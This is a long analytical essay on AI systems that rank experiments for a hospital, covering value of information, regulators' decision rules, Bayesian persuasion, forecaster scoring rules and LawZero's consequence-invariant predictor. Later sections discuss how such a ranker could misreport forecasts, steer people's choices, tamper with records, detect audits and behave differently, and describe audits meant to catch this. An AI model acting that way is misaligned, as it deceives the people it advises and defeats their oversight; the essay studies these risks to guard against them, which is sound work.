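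Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of exploration goal-free, but the reward works as a goal. Counting changes of mind is close to calculating the value of information for someone who only has to decide whether to call each hypothesis true or false and cares equally about every mistake. This would rank test E above test S for any value of $w$, because the hospital is less sure whether the drug works than whether it has the side effect. That ranking happens to be right when monitoring is available, but without monitoring it would lead a hospital with $w$ at 300 to run the wrong test.

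Surprise is also measured against the model's own beliefs, so a model would score a point for correcting a mistaken belief about something biologists have long known. The researchers accept this as a simplification and expect the gap between what models and biologists know to shrink as models learn more. Their experiments were all analyses of existing data, so testing 500 hypotheses took few resources. A hospital that can run only one trial a year needs a much better reason to choose a trial than the chance of a surprising result.

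### Which of these remedies chooses a goal?

| Remedy | What the AI supplies | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| People revise the list after each result | Forecasts | Which actions to add, and the value of any new consequence |
| The AI proposes actions for approval | Actions and forecasts | The purpose, which actions are acceptable, and the value of any new consequence |
| The ranking averages over possible uses | Possible uses and their chances | How much each user's gain counts |
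| A substitute such as surprise replaces the decision | A score for each experiment | Whether to use the substitute at all |

The first two remedies keep the hospital's goal, and people have to extend it only when a new consequence appears. Averaging requires people to choose a goal once the users' interests conflict, because no forecast can determine whose gains matter more. Only the last remedy replaces the hospital's purpose with a different one. Choosing the substitute also means choosing a goal, although in *AutoDiscovery* the researchers made that choice rather than the system.

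The argument that the ranker must construct goals is therefore too strong. When an action is missing from the list, somebody has to add something to the specification, but often it is a forecast or an idea rather than a goal. The argument holds best for research so basic that nobody can name the actions or their consequences. Somebody then has to say what kind of knowledge is worth having, but people can do that too, as funders do when they set aside money for mathematics.

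### Who set research priorities in 2026?

Developers of AI systems for science mostly left the choice of purpose to people. *Quo Vadis?*, a survey published in August 2026, found that such systems still worked under human supervision on tasks people gave them in ordinary language. King wrote that month that human scientists were still better at finding questions that are important and not just tractable.

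The line between a purpose and a task was already becoming less clear. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes a system that takes a broad problem from researchers and refines it into goals it can act on. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that Robin, a system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, suggests biological experiments, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses. If a hospital asked such a system to "make the new drug safer", the system would have to decide whether to look for a better dose, a test for patients at risk or a way to monitor them. Each option would require different experiments, and the hospital might see only the option the system picked.

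### How much delay does revising the list add?

A week spent revising the list adds little to a year-long trial. But in a robotic laboratory that finishes a round of tests each day, revising the list after every round would extend a hundred rounds from 100 days to 800. Revising it after every twenty rounds would bring the total down to 135 days, but some rounds would then be based on an outdated list.

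Whether a revision is worth the wait depends on the chance that it finds a useful option. If a review has a one-in-ten chance of raising the idea of monitoring before the hospital picks its only test, and the idea would otherwise come too late to affect that choice, the review is worth about 2 points. That would easily justify an hour's meeting before a trial, but probably not a week's delay before each of a hundred cheap tests.

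The ranker can shorten the reviews by working out which proposed actions would change the top of the ranking. With $w$ at 300, adding monitoring puts test E first as long as monitoring costs less than 65 points, so the committee only needs to know whether the cost is below 65. If a proposed action would leave the same test on top whatever its cost, the committee can consider it later, before the hospital decides about the drug. While the committee deliberates, the laboratory can run any test that ranks highly both with and without the proposed action.

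## Whose later choices should the ranking assume?

Even if the list of actions is complete, the ranking can be wrong when somebody other than the hospital chooses the action. The net-value formula assumes the Bayes act, but people and institutions often follow a different *decision rule* (a procedure for turning data into an action). Under some rules, even a free experiment whose results are always correct can do harm.

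Suppose $w$ is only 20. Without a test, adopting the drug is worth 25 − 6 = 19. If test S finds the side effect, adopting is still worth 5, so the hospital would adopt the drug anyway and the test is worth 0. But suppose a regulator withdraws the drug whenever a test finds the side effect. The hospital then gets 25 points with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 17.5, so test S is worth 17.5 − 19 = −1.5.

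Running test E as well makes the damage worse, because the regulator may then withdraw a drug that the hospital knows to be effective.

| Experiment, with $w$ = 20 | Value if the hospital decides | Value if the regulator withdraws on a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test E | 28 | 28 |
| Test S | 0 | −1.5 |
| Tests E and S together | 28 | 16 |

The standard formula gives test E and the pair the same value, 28. A hospital that ran both because it thought extra information could do no harm would lose 12 points.

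The regulator may put $w$ at 60, in which case it is right to withdraw a drug with the side effect, and test S is worth 10.5 by its own figures. The test and everyone's behaviour are the same in both calculations, so the ranker's goals must specify whose loss to use as well as whose rule to expect.

### When can information do harm?

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, by Sahel Iqbal and Tom Rainforth, proposes *usage-aware* design. It judges an experiment by its *usage risk*, the experimenter's expected loss when a given rule picks the action. The usage risk has two parts:

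$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi(y),\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] + C$$

Here $\ell$ is the experimenter's loss and $\pi$ is the rule. The first term on the right is the *Bayes risk*, the expected loss if the experimenter could take the Bayes act. $C$ is the *incompatibility cost*, the average extra loss when the rule determines the action. For test S, $C$ is 1.5 points, because there is a 0.3 chance of losing a drug worth 5 points. For the two tests together, it is 12 points, because there is a 0.15 chance of losing a drug worth 80 points.

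An experimenter who ignores the rule loses at most the incompatibility cost of the experiment they choose. Test E gives the regulator no finding to react to, so its incompatibility cost is zero, and it remains the best choice however the regulator would treat a side effect.

Iqbal and Rainforth also prove that, for rules that depend only on the experimenter's updated beliefs, more information never hurts exactly when the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of those beliefs. Concave means that no straight line between points on the function's curve rises above the curve. An experiment replaces the present belief with one of several sharper ones that average back to it, so the expected loss afterwards, averaged over the possible results, lies on such a line.

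When value is measured in points instead of losses, the line must never fall below the curve. With a 0.3 chance of the side effect, the drug is worth 19 points. Test S moves that chance either to 0, where the drug is worth 25, or to 1, where the regulator withdraws it and the hospital gets 0. At 0.3, the line joining those two outcomes is at 17.5, which is below 19, so the test lowers the expected value. The Bayes act always meets the condition, as Blackwell's theorem implies. When a rule fails the condition, there are pairs of experiments that the standard formula puts in the wrong order whatever loss it uses, so the hospital could not correct the ranking by adjusting $w$.

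Not knowing the rule can restore the guarantee. Suppose the regulator blocks the drug once the probability of the side effect reaches some threshold, and the hospital thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without a test, there is a 70 per cent chance that the regulator would allow the drug, in which case test S loses 1.5 points, and a 30 per cent chance that it would block the drug, in which case test S gains 17.5. On average, the test is worth 4.2 points.

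### A regulator and a sceptical consumer

In one simulation, Iqbal and Rainforth designed trials of a treatment that might help every patient, only those with a certain biological marker, or nobody. The experimenter thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it helps at least some patients, and values approval by the benefit to future patients. Given those beliefs, immediately approving the treatment for everyone is worth €87.5 million. Running the best single-stage trial and then making the best decision is worth €75.5 million, because of the trial's cost. Under the standard calculation, it is therefore better not to run a trial.

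The regulator, however, approves nothing without a significant test result, so running no trial is worth 0. A trial designed for the regulator's actual test, with a chance to change course halfway, is worth about €58 million. Comparing this with 0 overstates the method's benefit, because any real sponsor knows that regulators want trials. A fairer comparison is with the best single-stage trial for the same test, which is worth about €52 million. Guessing wrongly which of two tests the regulator would use cost only about €0.2 million.

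By these figures, the regulator's insistence on evidence costs about €30 million. But the €87.5 million depends on the experimenter's beliefs, and if a regulator approved treatments based on sponsors' beliefs, sponsors would probably start reporting very optimistic ones.

In the second simulation, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a consumer accepts or rejects it. The batch has 16 zones. Each inspection destroys eight units from one zone, and the manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections. The manufacturer starts 60 per cent sure that a batch is good. The consumer starts at 40 per cent, suspects four zones in particular, and accepts only if at least 80 per cent sure. The manufacturer loses 1 if the consumer decides wrongly, plus 0.004 per inspection.

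| What the manufacturer's inspections were for | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random zones, all 30 inspections) | 0.524 |
| Information gain, all 30 inspections | 0.432 |
| The manufacturer's own decision, stopping when it was settled | 0.648 |
| The manufacturer's own decision, all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
| The consumer's decision, stopping when it was settled | 0.265 |

The manufacturer did worst when it stopped inspecting as soon as it had made up its own mind. The consumer then accepted fewer than 1 per cent of lots. Making no inspections would have been better. The consumer would have rejected every lot, and because 60 per cent of lots are good, the loss would have been 0.6. The usage-aware program made 96 per cent of its first five inspections in the four zones that the consumer suspected, compared with 15 per cent for the program that planned for the manufacturer's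 own decision.

A wrong forecast of the rule sometimes matters more than it did in the drug trial. In a third simulation, the program chose which parts of a handwritten digit to measure for an image classifier trained mostly on sharp measurements of the tops of digits. The same program did worse when its measurements went to a classifier trained mostly on the bottoms. Once the measurements were fairly precise, even a fixed plan made for the second classifier did better than the program.

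When several people will use the data, the experimenter can minimize either the average loss over their rules or the worst loss. Choosing between these is a matter of preference.

Designing experiments around a decision rule also leaves the rule in place. Li and colleagues designed pilot trials around a significance test, but say they are not defending such tests. A principal who can influence the rule should ask whether changing it would gain more than any experiment would.

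### What is it worth to get a result used?

Health economists faced the same problem because doctors often ignore official advice or follow it slowly. In *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008) compare what the health service would gain from perfect information with what it would gain if everyone acted on the information it already has. They call the second gain the value of perfect implementation. They estimate both for three treatments that Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence had assessed, using simplified models and valuing each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £30,000.

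| Treatment | Patients treated as the evidence recommends | Perfect information | Perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat for obesity | 50.4% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Zanamivir for influenza | 0.34% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Leaving healthy wisdom teeth in place | 20% | £0 | £5.7m |

Evidence already showed that removing healthy wisdom teeth did no good, but 80 per cent of the patients concerned had them removed. Another trial would have been worth nothing, while getting clinicians to stop the removals was worth up to £5.7 million. A ranker that orders only experiments would correctly put the trial last, but it would leave out the better use of the money. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of the field, found that estimating the value of changing clinical practice was the most common approach, used in 16 studies.

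Fenwick and colleagues point out that research can also make practice worse. A trial might strengthen the evidence that an overpriced drug works, and doctors might then prescribe more of it even though its benefits still don't justify its price. The simulated doctors in SWOG's calculations behaved this way.

*Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (Heath, 2021) assumes that more doctors will adopt a treatment if the study's result is more convincing. In the paper's example, a new treatment is worth $5,600 more per patient than the old one on average, but has only a 57 per cent chance of being the better choice. No doctor uses it until that chance reaches 60 per cent. Uptake then rises steadily, with half of doctors using it at 80 per cent and all of them at 100 per cent.

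The standard formula gives no value to a result that only confirms the new treatment is better, because adopting it is already the best choice on current evidence. In Heath's version, such a result is valuable because it leads clinicians to switch. A study of side effects in 60 people is worth about $6,100 per patient, a study of quality of life in 100 people about $1,900, and a randomized trial of 400 people about $1,800.

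Grimm et al. argue in *Over estimating value of further research* that ignoring uptake may make research look too valuable, since many patients will never get the treatment it supports. Heath notes that ignoring uptake can also make research look less valuable than it is. She accepts that somebody has to specify how uptake responds to evidence, which may be hard to find out, and suggests trying several assumptions to see whether the result changes.

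If most of a study's value comes from convincing clinicians, there may be a cheaper way to convince them. Fenwick and colleagues object to methods that mix the two kinds of value, because changing behaviour is not the main reason for clinical research. Mixing them can also lead a ranker to choose studies for their power to change minds.

### Evidence chosen to persuade

The manufacturer in the simulation chose its inspections to persuade the consumer, but its loss function penalized accepting a bad lot as heavily as rejecting a good one. It therefore gained only when the consumer made what the manufacturer believed was the right decision. If the loss had counted only rejected lots, the same program would have looked for the evidence that would sell the most goods.

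Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. One party can influence another's choice without lying, by choosing how to produce the evidence. The other party sees the result and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its own beliefs and goals.

Suppose $w$ is 100, so that adopting the drug without a test is worth −5 and the hospital would keep the old one. The drug's maker profits from every adoption and chooses the test. The accurate test E would lead to adoption half the time and is worth 35 points to the hospital. The maker would prefer a lenient test that passes every effective drug and 80 per cent of ineffective ones. A pass on that test raises the probability that the drug works from 50 to only 56 per cent, but this is enough for the hospital to adopt it, since the threshold is just over 53 per cent. The hospital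 would then adopt the drug 90 per cent of the time, and the test would be worth 3 points to it.

The hospital is still slightly better off than with no test. Iqbal and Rainforth explain why this is true in general. If the hospital sees all the data and knows the test's error rates, it will revise its beliefs correctly even if it doesn't know why the maker picked that test. If it then takes the Bayes act on those beliefs, it cannot expect to do worse than it would with no data. But this guarantees only that the test is no worse than having no data, and here the hospital gave up 32 of the 35 points it could have had.

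The guarantee also disappears if the maker hides results. Suppose $w$ is 260, so the hospital needs to be about 85 per cent sure that the drug works. The maker runs the error-prone version of test E three times, with independent errors, and reports a pass if any run gives one. If the hospital thinks there was only one run, it will be 90 per cent sure after a pass, when it should be 79 per cent sure. One test, reported honestly, would have been worth 3.5 points to the hospital, but this report leaves it about 6.4 points worse off.

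A ranker can do something similar by leaving an experiment off the list, even though it does not report results. If it showed the hospital the lenient test and omitted test E, the stated value of 3 points would be correct, but the hospital would not know that it could have had 35.

### Whose loss is it?

| Case | Who acts | Whose loss the design reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Trial for a regulator | The regulator | Society's, on the experimenter's beliefs |
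| Inspection for a consumer | The consumer | The manufacturer's |
| Research on a treatment with low uptake | Clinicians | The health system's |
| Lenient drug test | The hospital | The maker's |

All four designs need a forecast of how somebody will react. The forecast is harmless in itself, and in the first and third cases it probably helps patients. The lenient test is objectionable because the maker's loss differs sharply from that of the hospital that has to act. The consumer case is intermediate. The consumer regards accepting a bad lot as four times as bad as rejecting a good one, while the manufacturer regards them as equally bad. Even so, the consumer would probably have asked for inspections in much the same zones.

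The hardest case involves only the hospital, with no regulator. Suppose $w$ is 20, but the ranker predicts that the hospital's own board will panic and drop the drug if test S finds the side effect. Using the hospital's stated loss, the ranker gives test S a value of −1.5 and puts it last. The ranker is then protecting the board from information because it expects the board to misuse it. But the board might be right, since dropping the drug after such a finding makes sense for any $w$ above 25. Its predicted reaction could be better evidence of what it wants than the stated figure of 20.

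The ranker should therefore report the conflict instead of resolving it. The board could raise $w$. If it stands by 20, it could sign a rule, before the test, requiring it to adopt the drug even if the side effect turns up. If it follows that rule, test S is worth 0 again and the forecast no longer matters.

### Keeping prediction apart from steering

The simplest protection is to show two values for every experiment, one assuming the Bayes act and one assuming the forecast behaviour, as in the table for $w$ = 20. If ranking by the two values gives different orders, people can see that a prediction about somebody's reaction decided the ranking, and can ask whether they believe that prediction. The principal should also state whose loss is used to calculate both values.

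The hospital can also separate the forecaster from the rest of the ranker. It can train the forecaster only to predict reactions accurately, using records of how regulators and doctors responded to past studies, so the forecaster gets no reward when they adopt a drug. A system rewarded for adoptions would also learn to predict reactions, but only in order to increase adoptions.

To prevent abuses like the lenient test, a regulator could set a minimum for how much the people affected must expect to gain. If the drug's maker had to choose a test worth at least 30 points to the hospital, the most lenient one it could choose would pass one ineffective drug in eight, and the hospital would adopt the drug 56 per cent of the time instead of 90. In *Designing Persuasive Experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) study trials under this kind of minimum. They find that, under the usual bell-curve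 assumptions, the best way to divide patients between treatments does not depend on the experimenter's objectives, so a regulator could prescribe the division without knowing what the sponsor wants. In simulations based on past clinical trials, their designs needed on average over 48 per cent fewer patients than classical designs that did as much good for society.

The floor has to be defined in terms of the hospital's utility, so somebody still has to supply $w$. The floor also works only if the hospital sees every result, which is a reason to register each test before it starts and publish the outcome whatever it is.

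A blunter protection is to refuse all forecasts of behaviour, as LawZero proposes for the public version of its system. A reasonable compromise is to allow forecasts about outsiders, such as the regulator, but assume that the principal will take the Bayes act. The ranker then has no model of the people it advises, though a regulator's staff, whose behaviour it can forecast, may read the same ranking.

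None of these measures reliably detects bias in the forecaster itself. A biased forecaster could push a study to the bottom of the list by predicting that doctors would ignore the result. An auditor can compare that prediction with what doctors later do only if somebody runs the study, and people rarely run low-ranked studies. The hospital could occasionally choose an inexpensive, low-ranked study at random and run it to see whether doctors ignore the result.

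## Does filling gaps in the specification give the AI goals of its own?

A forecaster that wrongly predicts that doctors will ignore a study may have made an honest mistake, or it may favour some outcomes and shade its forecasts to suit. There is an argument that every ranker must favour some outcomes, however carefully its designers try to prevent this:

1. A complete ranking of experiments needs utilities.
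2. No principal supplies all of them.
3. The ranker fills in the rest.
4. Whoever fills in utilities has goals of its own.

The first two premises are nearly true. Without utilities, a ranker can order only a few pairs of experiments, such as an accurate test and an error-prone version of it. SWOG's members never agreed on whether drug prices counted, and business students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. It is less clear that the ranker has to fill the gaps, or that filling them would give it goals.

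### Can the ranker leave the values to somebody else?

Philosophers have disputed a similar claim about scientists since the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal amount of poison should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Statistical conventions, such as accepting a one-in-twenty risk of error, still depend on a value judgement because somebody chose the acceptable risk.

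Rudner's opponents, who wanted to keep values out of science, agreed that scientists need values to choose which problems to study. They held that this choice comes before science and is not part of its method, so Rudner did not rely on it in his own argument. But making this choice is the whole job of an AI that ranks experiments, so the AI must get values from some source.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide, rather than accept any hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for children, so a single decision to accept or reject the batch will be wrong for either the vet or the physician. Applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong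 answer for every less demanding use. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both of them the same probability or make a separate decision for each use.

A ranker has the same two options. It can report only probabilities and let each hospital compute a ranking with its own $w$. Or it can produce one ranking for the hospital with $w$ at 60 and another for the hospital with $w$ at 300. It has to choose between the hospitals' values of $w$ only if somebody demands a single list for both.

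Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that his view needed a better theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it did not much resemble ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

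Rudner's point applies to a ranker that estimates values by simulation, because the program must stop at some point and print a number. Suppose it has estimated test E at 20 points and test S at 17.5, and each estimate is typically off by 3. Whether it should keep simulating depends on how much a mistake would matter. It can stop if a point stands for a few dollars, but it should continue if a point stands for a life. People can write a stopping rule into the specification, although they may not realize they need one.

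Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) revived Rudner's conclusion by examining the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. She argues that science advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. Rounding the probabilities in a ranker's display can involve such a judgement. If the display rounds to the nearest 10 per cent, a drug that is 94 per cent likely to work appears as 90 per cent. A hospital with $w$ at 300 would adopt the drug only above about 93 per cent, so it wrongly keeps the old one. A hospital with $w$ at 60 needs only about 45 per cent, so the rounding does no harm. The designer's choice of scale has served the second hospital better than the first, perhaps without the designer knowing about either.

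The philosopher Gregor Betz disagrees. He thinks scientists can avoid such judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, for example by stating what follows if some assumption holds. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, as a model. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

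A ranker follows Betz's advice when it leaves $w$ blank and reports only the values of $w$ at which the order of the tests changes. If many numbers are missing, however, somebody has to choose which conditions to show. This supports Steele, but people can make that choice instead of the AI by fixing a rule in advance, such as showing the three missing numbers that most affect the top of the list.

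So the premise that the ranker fills in the rest is not always true. A ranker can return several rankings, or one with conditions attached. But if the hospital insists on a single list and has no time to answer questions, the ranker has to supply the missing number itself.

### Does filling in a number amount to having a goal?

Suppose the hospital hasn't supplied $w$ and wants one list. The software might use a default of 100 that a designer typed in, the median figure from other hospitals, or an estimate of what this hospital would say. In each case the number comes from people, even if the AI did the estimating. The ranker should print the number and its source next to the ranking. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity in science required being precise about which value judgements people were making.

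Training can also produce a number that nobody chose. If developers reward a ranker whenever a committee likes its list, it might learn to overrate experiments that sound impressive. Nobody wanted that preference, so it is a better candidate for a goal of the AI's own.

A system can represent a goal, compute with it, or pursue it. A file represents the goal when it records that a hospital's $w$ is 300. A spreadsheet computes with the goal when it works out that test S should come first. A system pursues the goal when it adjusts its outputs to bring the goal about. If the hospital announced that it would run whichever test came last, the spreadsheet would still put S first, but a system pursuing the goal would put S last so that the hospital would run it.

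| What the system does with the goal | Its ranking before the announcement | Its ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Represents it | None | None |
| Computes with it | S, then E | S, then E |
| Pursues it | S, then E | E, then S |

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars": affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. All three pillars are matters of degree, and a system is an agent to the extent that it scores high on all of them. Fornasiere and colleagues think removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger, and they want to build a system that is highly intelligent but has few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

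One test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine meets this test because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that only predicts human text does not, but developers can easily make it goal-directed by rewarding it for results or by building it into software that sets it tasks.

By this test, any nonzero default for $w$ breaks a symmetry, because it treats the side effect as better or worse than no side effect. But a nonzero $w$ that the hospital supplies does the same, as does a spreadsheet containing either number. So whoever fills in utilities has goals only in a very weak sense. The worrying case is a ranker that keeps favouring an outcome after people have replaced the number, or that changes its outputs to get what it favours.

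Critics of Scientist AI think the line between agents and other systems is less sharp than this. Someone could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality. If its owner then calls the top-rated output a "move" instead of a "classification", the same AI is playing chess. Likewise, a ranker becomes an experimenter, without any internal change, once somebody connects it to a robot that runs the top-ranked experiment.

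The objection shows that inspecting one part of a system is not enough to tell how much agency the whole system has. The classifier also contains a goal, since a good chess move is one that helps to win, but it differs from a system that tries to win. If its owner began playing the move it rated worst, the classifier would keep giving the same ratings and the owner would lose. A system that was trying to win, and knew what its owner was doing, would give the best move the lowest rating.

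### Swapping the goal and looking for a stake

An auditor can test a ranker by giving it a different specification and checking whether the ranking changes as it should. Raising $w$ from 60 to 300 should move test S ahead of test E, but checking only those two values is not enough. Suppose training has left the ranker with a tendency to add 5 points to test S. It still correctly puts test E first at 60 and test S first at 300. At 200, test E is worth 20 points and test S 17.5, but the ranker scores test S at 22.5 and puts it first. An auditor who tried the values in between would find that the order changes at about 183 instead of 217.

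The auditor should include specifications that no real hospital would write. Otherwise, a system that has learned what hospitals usually want could pass by ignoring the specification and guessing. The auditor should also leave $w$ blank and change only the default. If the ranking doesn't change, the system is getting its value for $w$ from somewhere other than the default.

It also matters whether the system gains anything from what people do with its answers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) examines an expert who has a stake in the decision her forecast will influence. Unless the scoring rule corrects for this, she has an incentive to misreport her beliefs to get the decision she prefers.

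Even a tiny interest in which test is run can be enough to make misreporting worthwhile for the predictor. Suppose $w$ is 200 and the predictor's honest estimate for the side effect is 30 per cent, which puts test E ahead. If it reports slightly more than 33.3 per cent, test S moves ahead. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The false report raises the average penalty by only about 0.001, while the worst possible forecast gets a penalty of 1. A predictor that gained more than 0.001 from test S being run would do better to misreport.

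Testing outputs is also unreliable if the ranker can tell when it is being tested. It could follow every swapped specification during an audit and do something else afterwards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) cites evidence that some AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Auditors therefore also need to know what the ranker's developers rewarded during training.

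### What happens if the hospital pays for good advice?

Rewarding a ranker for accurate forecasts is less safe than it sounds, because nobody can check its forecasts about tests that the hospital doesn't run. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that the usual scoring rules do not produce truthful reports in this situation.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action to a principal and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, sees what happens, and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. If the payment rewards accuracy, the expert does best by recommending an action whose outcome is easy to predict. In the paper's example, the best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to turn out badly. The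 expert recommends the bad action because predicting its outcome earns a perfect score.

This bias would ruin a ranker, because an experiment with a predictable result is not worth running. Under the quadratic rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, an honest forecaster's average score is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible results. That gives 0.5 for test E, 0.58 for test S, and 1 for a test whose result everyone already knows. If developers trained a ranker to maximize this score, it would put the useless test first.

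Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem has no complete solution. If a payment scheme never gives the expert a reason to recommend the wrong action, the only thing it can strictly reward him for predicting honestly about the recommended action's outcome is the principal's expected utility. It cannot also give him a positive incentive to be honest about, say, the probability of one particular outcome. They also show that every such scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. One simple version, for cases where the expected utility is positive, pays

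$$m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

where $m$ is the utility that the expert predicts and $y$ is the utility that the principal then gets. An expert who expects a utility of $\mu$ does best by reporting $m = \mu$, and can expect to receive $\mu^2/2$. This grows with $\mu$, so he also does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility. In effect, he buys shares that each pay one unit per point of utility, at a price that rises as he buys more, and he stops when the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth.

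With $w$ at 60, the hospital can expect 41 points if it runs test E before deciding and 17.5 if it runs test S. An expert can expect a payment of about 840 if he recommends test E and about 153 if he recommends test S, so he has a strong reason to give the right advice.

This is a good contract for a human consultant, but it gives a capable AI a stake in the outcome, because the AI gains whenever the hospital's recorded utility goes up. The AI could raise that figure by giving better advice, but also by pressuring doctors or tampering with the record. The contract doesn't fill gaps in the specification either. If the hospital forgot to include the side effect, an adviser rewarded for the hospital's stated utility has no reason to mention it.

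There are other ways to keep the forecasts honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* finds that a decision maker can strictly reward accurate predictions about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. A hospital would then occasionally have to run tests it knew were poor. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses. With a suitable rule for choosing among their predictions, the decision maker gets its preferred action in every equilibrium. This is plausibly because an easily predicted experiment gives no predictor an advantage when all of them predict it equally well.

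### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's researchers want to remove the stake altogether through *consequence invariance*, which means that a prediction's effects on the world never influence training. As Fornasiere and colleagues define it, the predictor and every update to it must stay the same whatever utility anyone assigns to those effects. The predictor learns to explain a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues also rule out less obvious feedback, such as keeping several versions of a predictor and choosing the one whose forecasts turned out best after release. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new predictor, but not to the current training run.

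A predictor that has learned this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its training would include questions like "if you gave this answer, how likely would that event be?" for many possible answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting the predictor to answer these questions accurately is still an open problem.

Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. Suppose that clinicians will enrol patients in a trial only if the ranker forecasts that the trial will recruit enough of them. Forecasts of success and failure would then both be correct, so no amount of data can determine which to publish. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested making forecasts for an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, but the hospital wants to know what will happen in the real one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that involves the least commitment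 about the future. The 2026 paper leaves the choice to a separate program, which fills the gap in the specification with explicit criteria that people can audit.

That paper also gives a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, the researchers imagine a vast number of predictors with random settings and group them by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

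How reassuring the bound is depends on $R$ and $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many mutually consistent false forecasts, which a random network would almost never produce. They argue that $C$ is small because training that takes no account of consequences would favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public statement about the paper, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

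One assumption is that the data and starting beliefs are neutral. Another is that developers can convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what, so that the predictor explains people's claims instead of imitating them. The paper sets out requirements for this conversion but does not give a finished method.

The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as steering a hospital's research in one direction for years. It fits less well when one error is enough, as when a single slightly false probability put test S ahead of test E. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and agentic systems that people build on top of the predictor.

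The exclusion of agentic systems matters most here, because a ranker is a program built on a predictor. A ranker that combines the predictor's probabilities with the hospital's utilities and prints a list adds very little agency, but one that fills in missing utilities, has a robot run the top experiment, and trains the next predictor on the results adds a lot. Its rankings would also determine which data the next predictor learns from, so bias in them could undermine the assumption that the data are neutral. LawZero says its current research focuses on agentic extensions, so the case for their safety has yet to be made.

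### When does a ranking become a decision?

In the model Oesterheld and Conitzer use, the principal always follows the expert's recommendation, so the expert effectively chooses the action. Hospital staff could gradually come to treat a ranker the same way, always running its top-ranked test. The ranker would then have gained what Fornasiere and colleagues call affordances, without any change to its software.

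Following every ranking does not always mean giving up the decision, though. If a hospital sets $w$ at 300, thinks through what that implies, and then runs whichever test ranks first, it has made its decision in advance. Changing $w$ would change which test it runs.

The hospital loses control when the ranking depends on a number that it neither supplied nor approved. Suppose it left $w$ blank and the software used 100, but the hospital would have said 300 if asked. If tests are free, the ranker puts test E first, and by running it the hospital loses 12.5 points compared with test S. Whoever set the default chose the test, unless the number came from the ranker's training, in which case no person did.

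A record of approvals cannot show which of these is happening, since a committee that has approved 200 rankings in a row may have checked all of them or none. An auditor could occasionally show the committee a deliberately wrong ranking, such as one computed with a tenth of the correct $w$, and reveal the error before anyone runs a test. A committee that catches 18 out of 20 such errors is still making the decisions. If it catches only two, the hospital should treat the ranker as choosing the experiments and apply the safeguards it would require for an AI that ran them itself.
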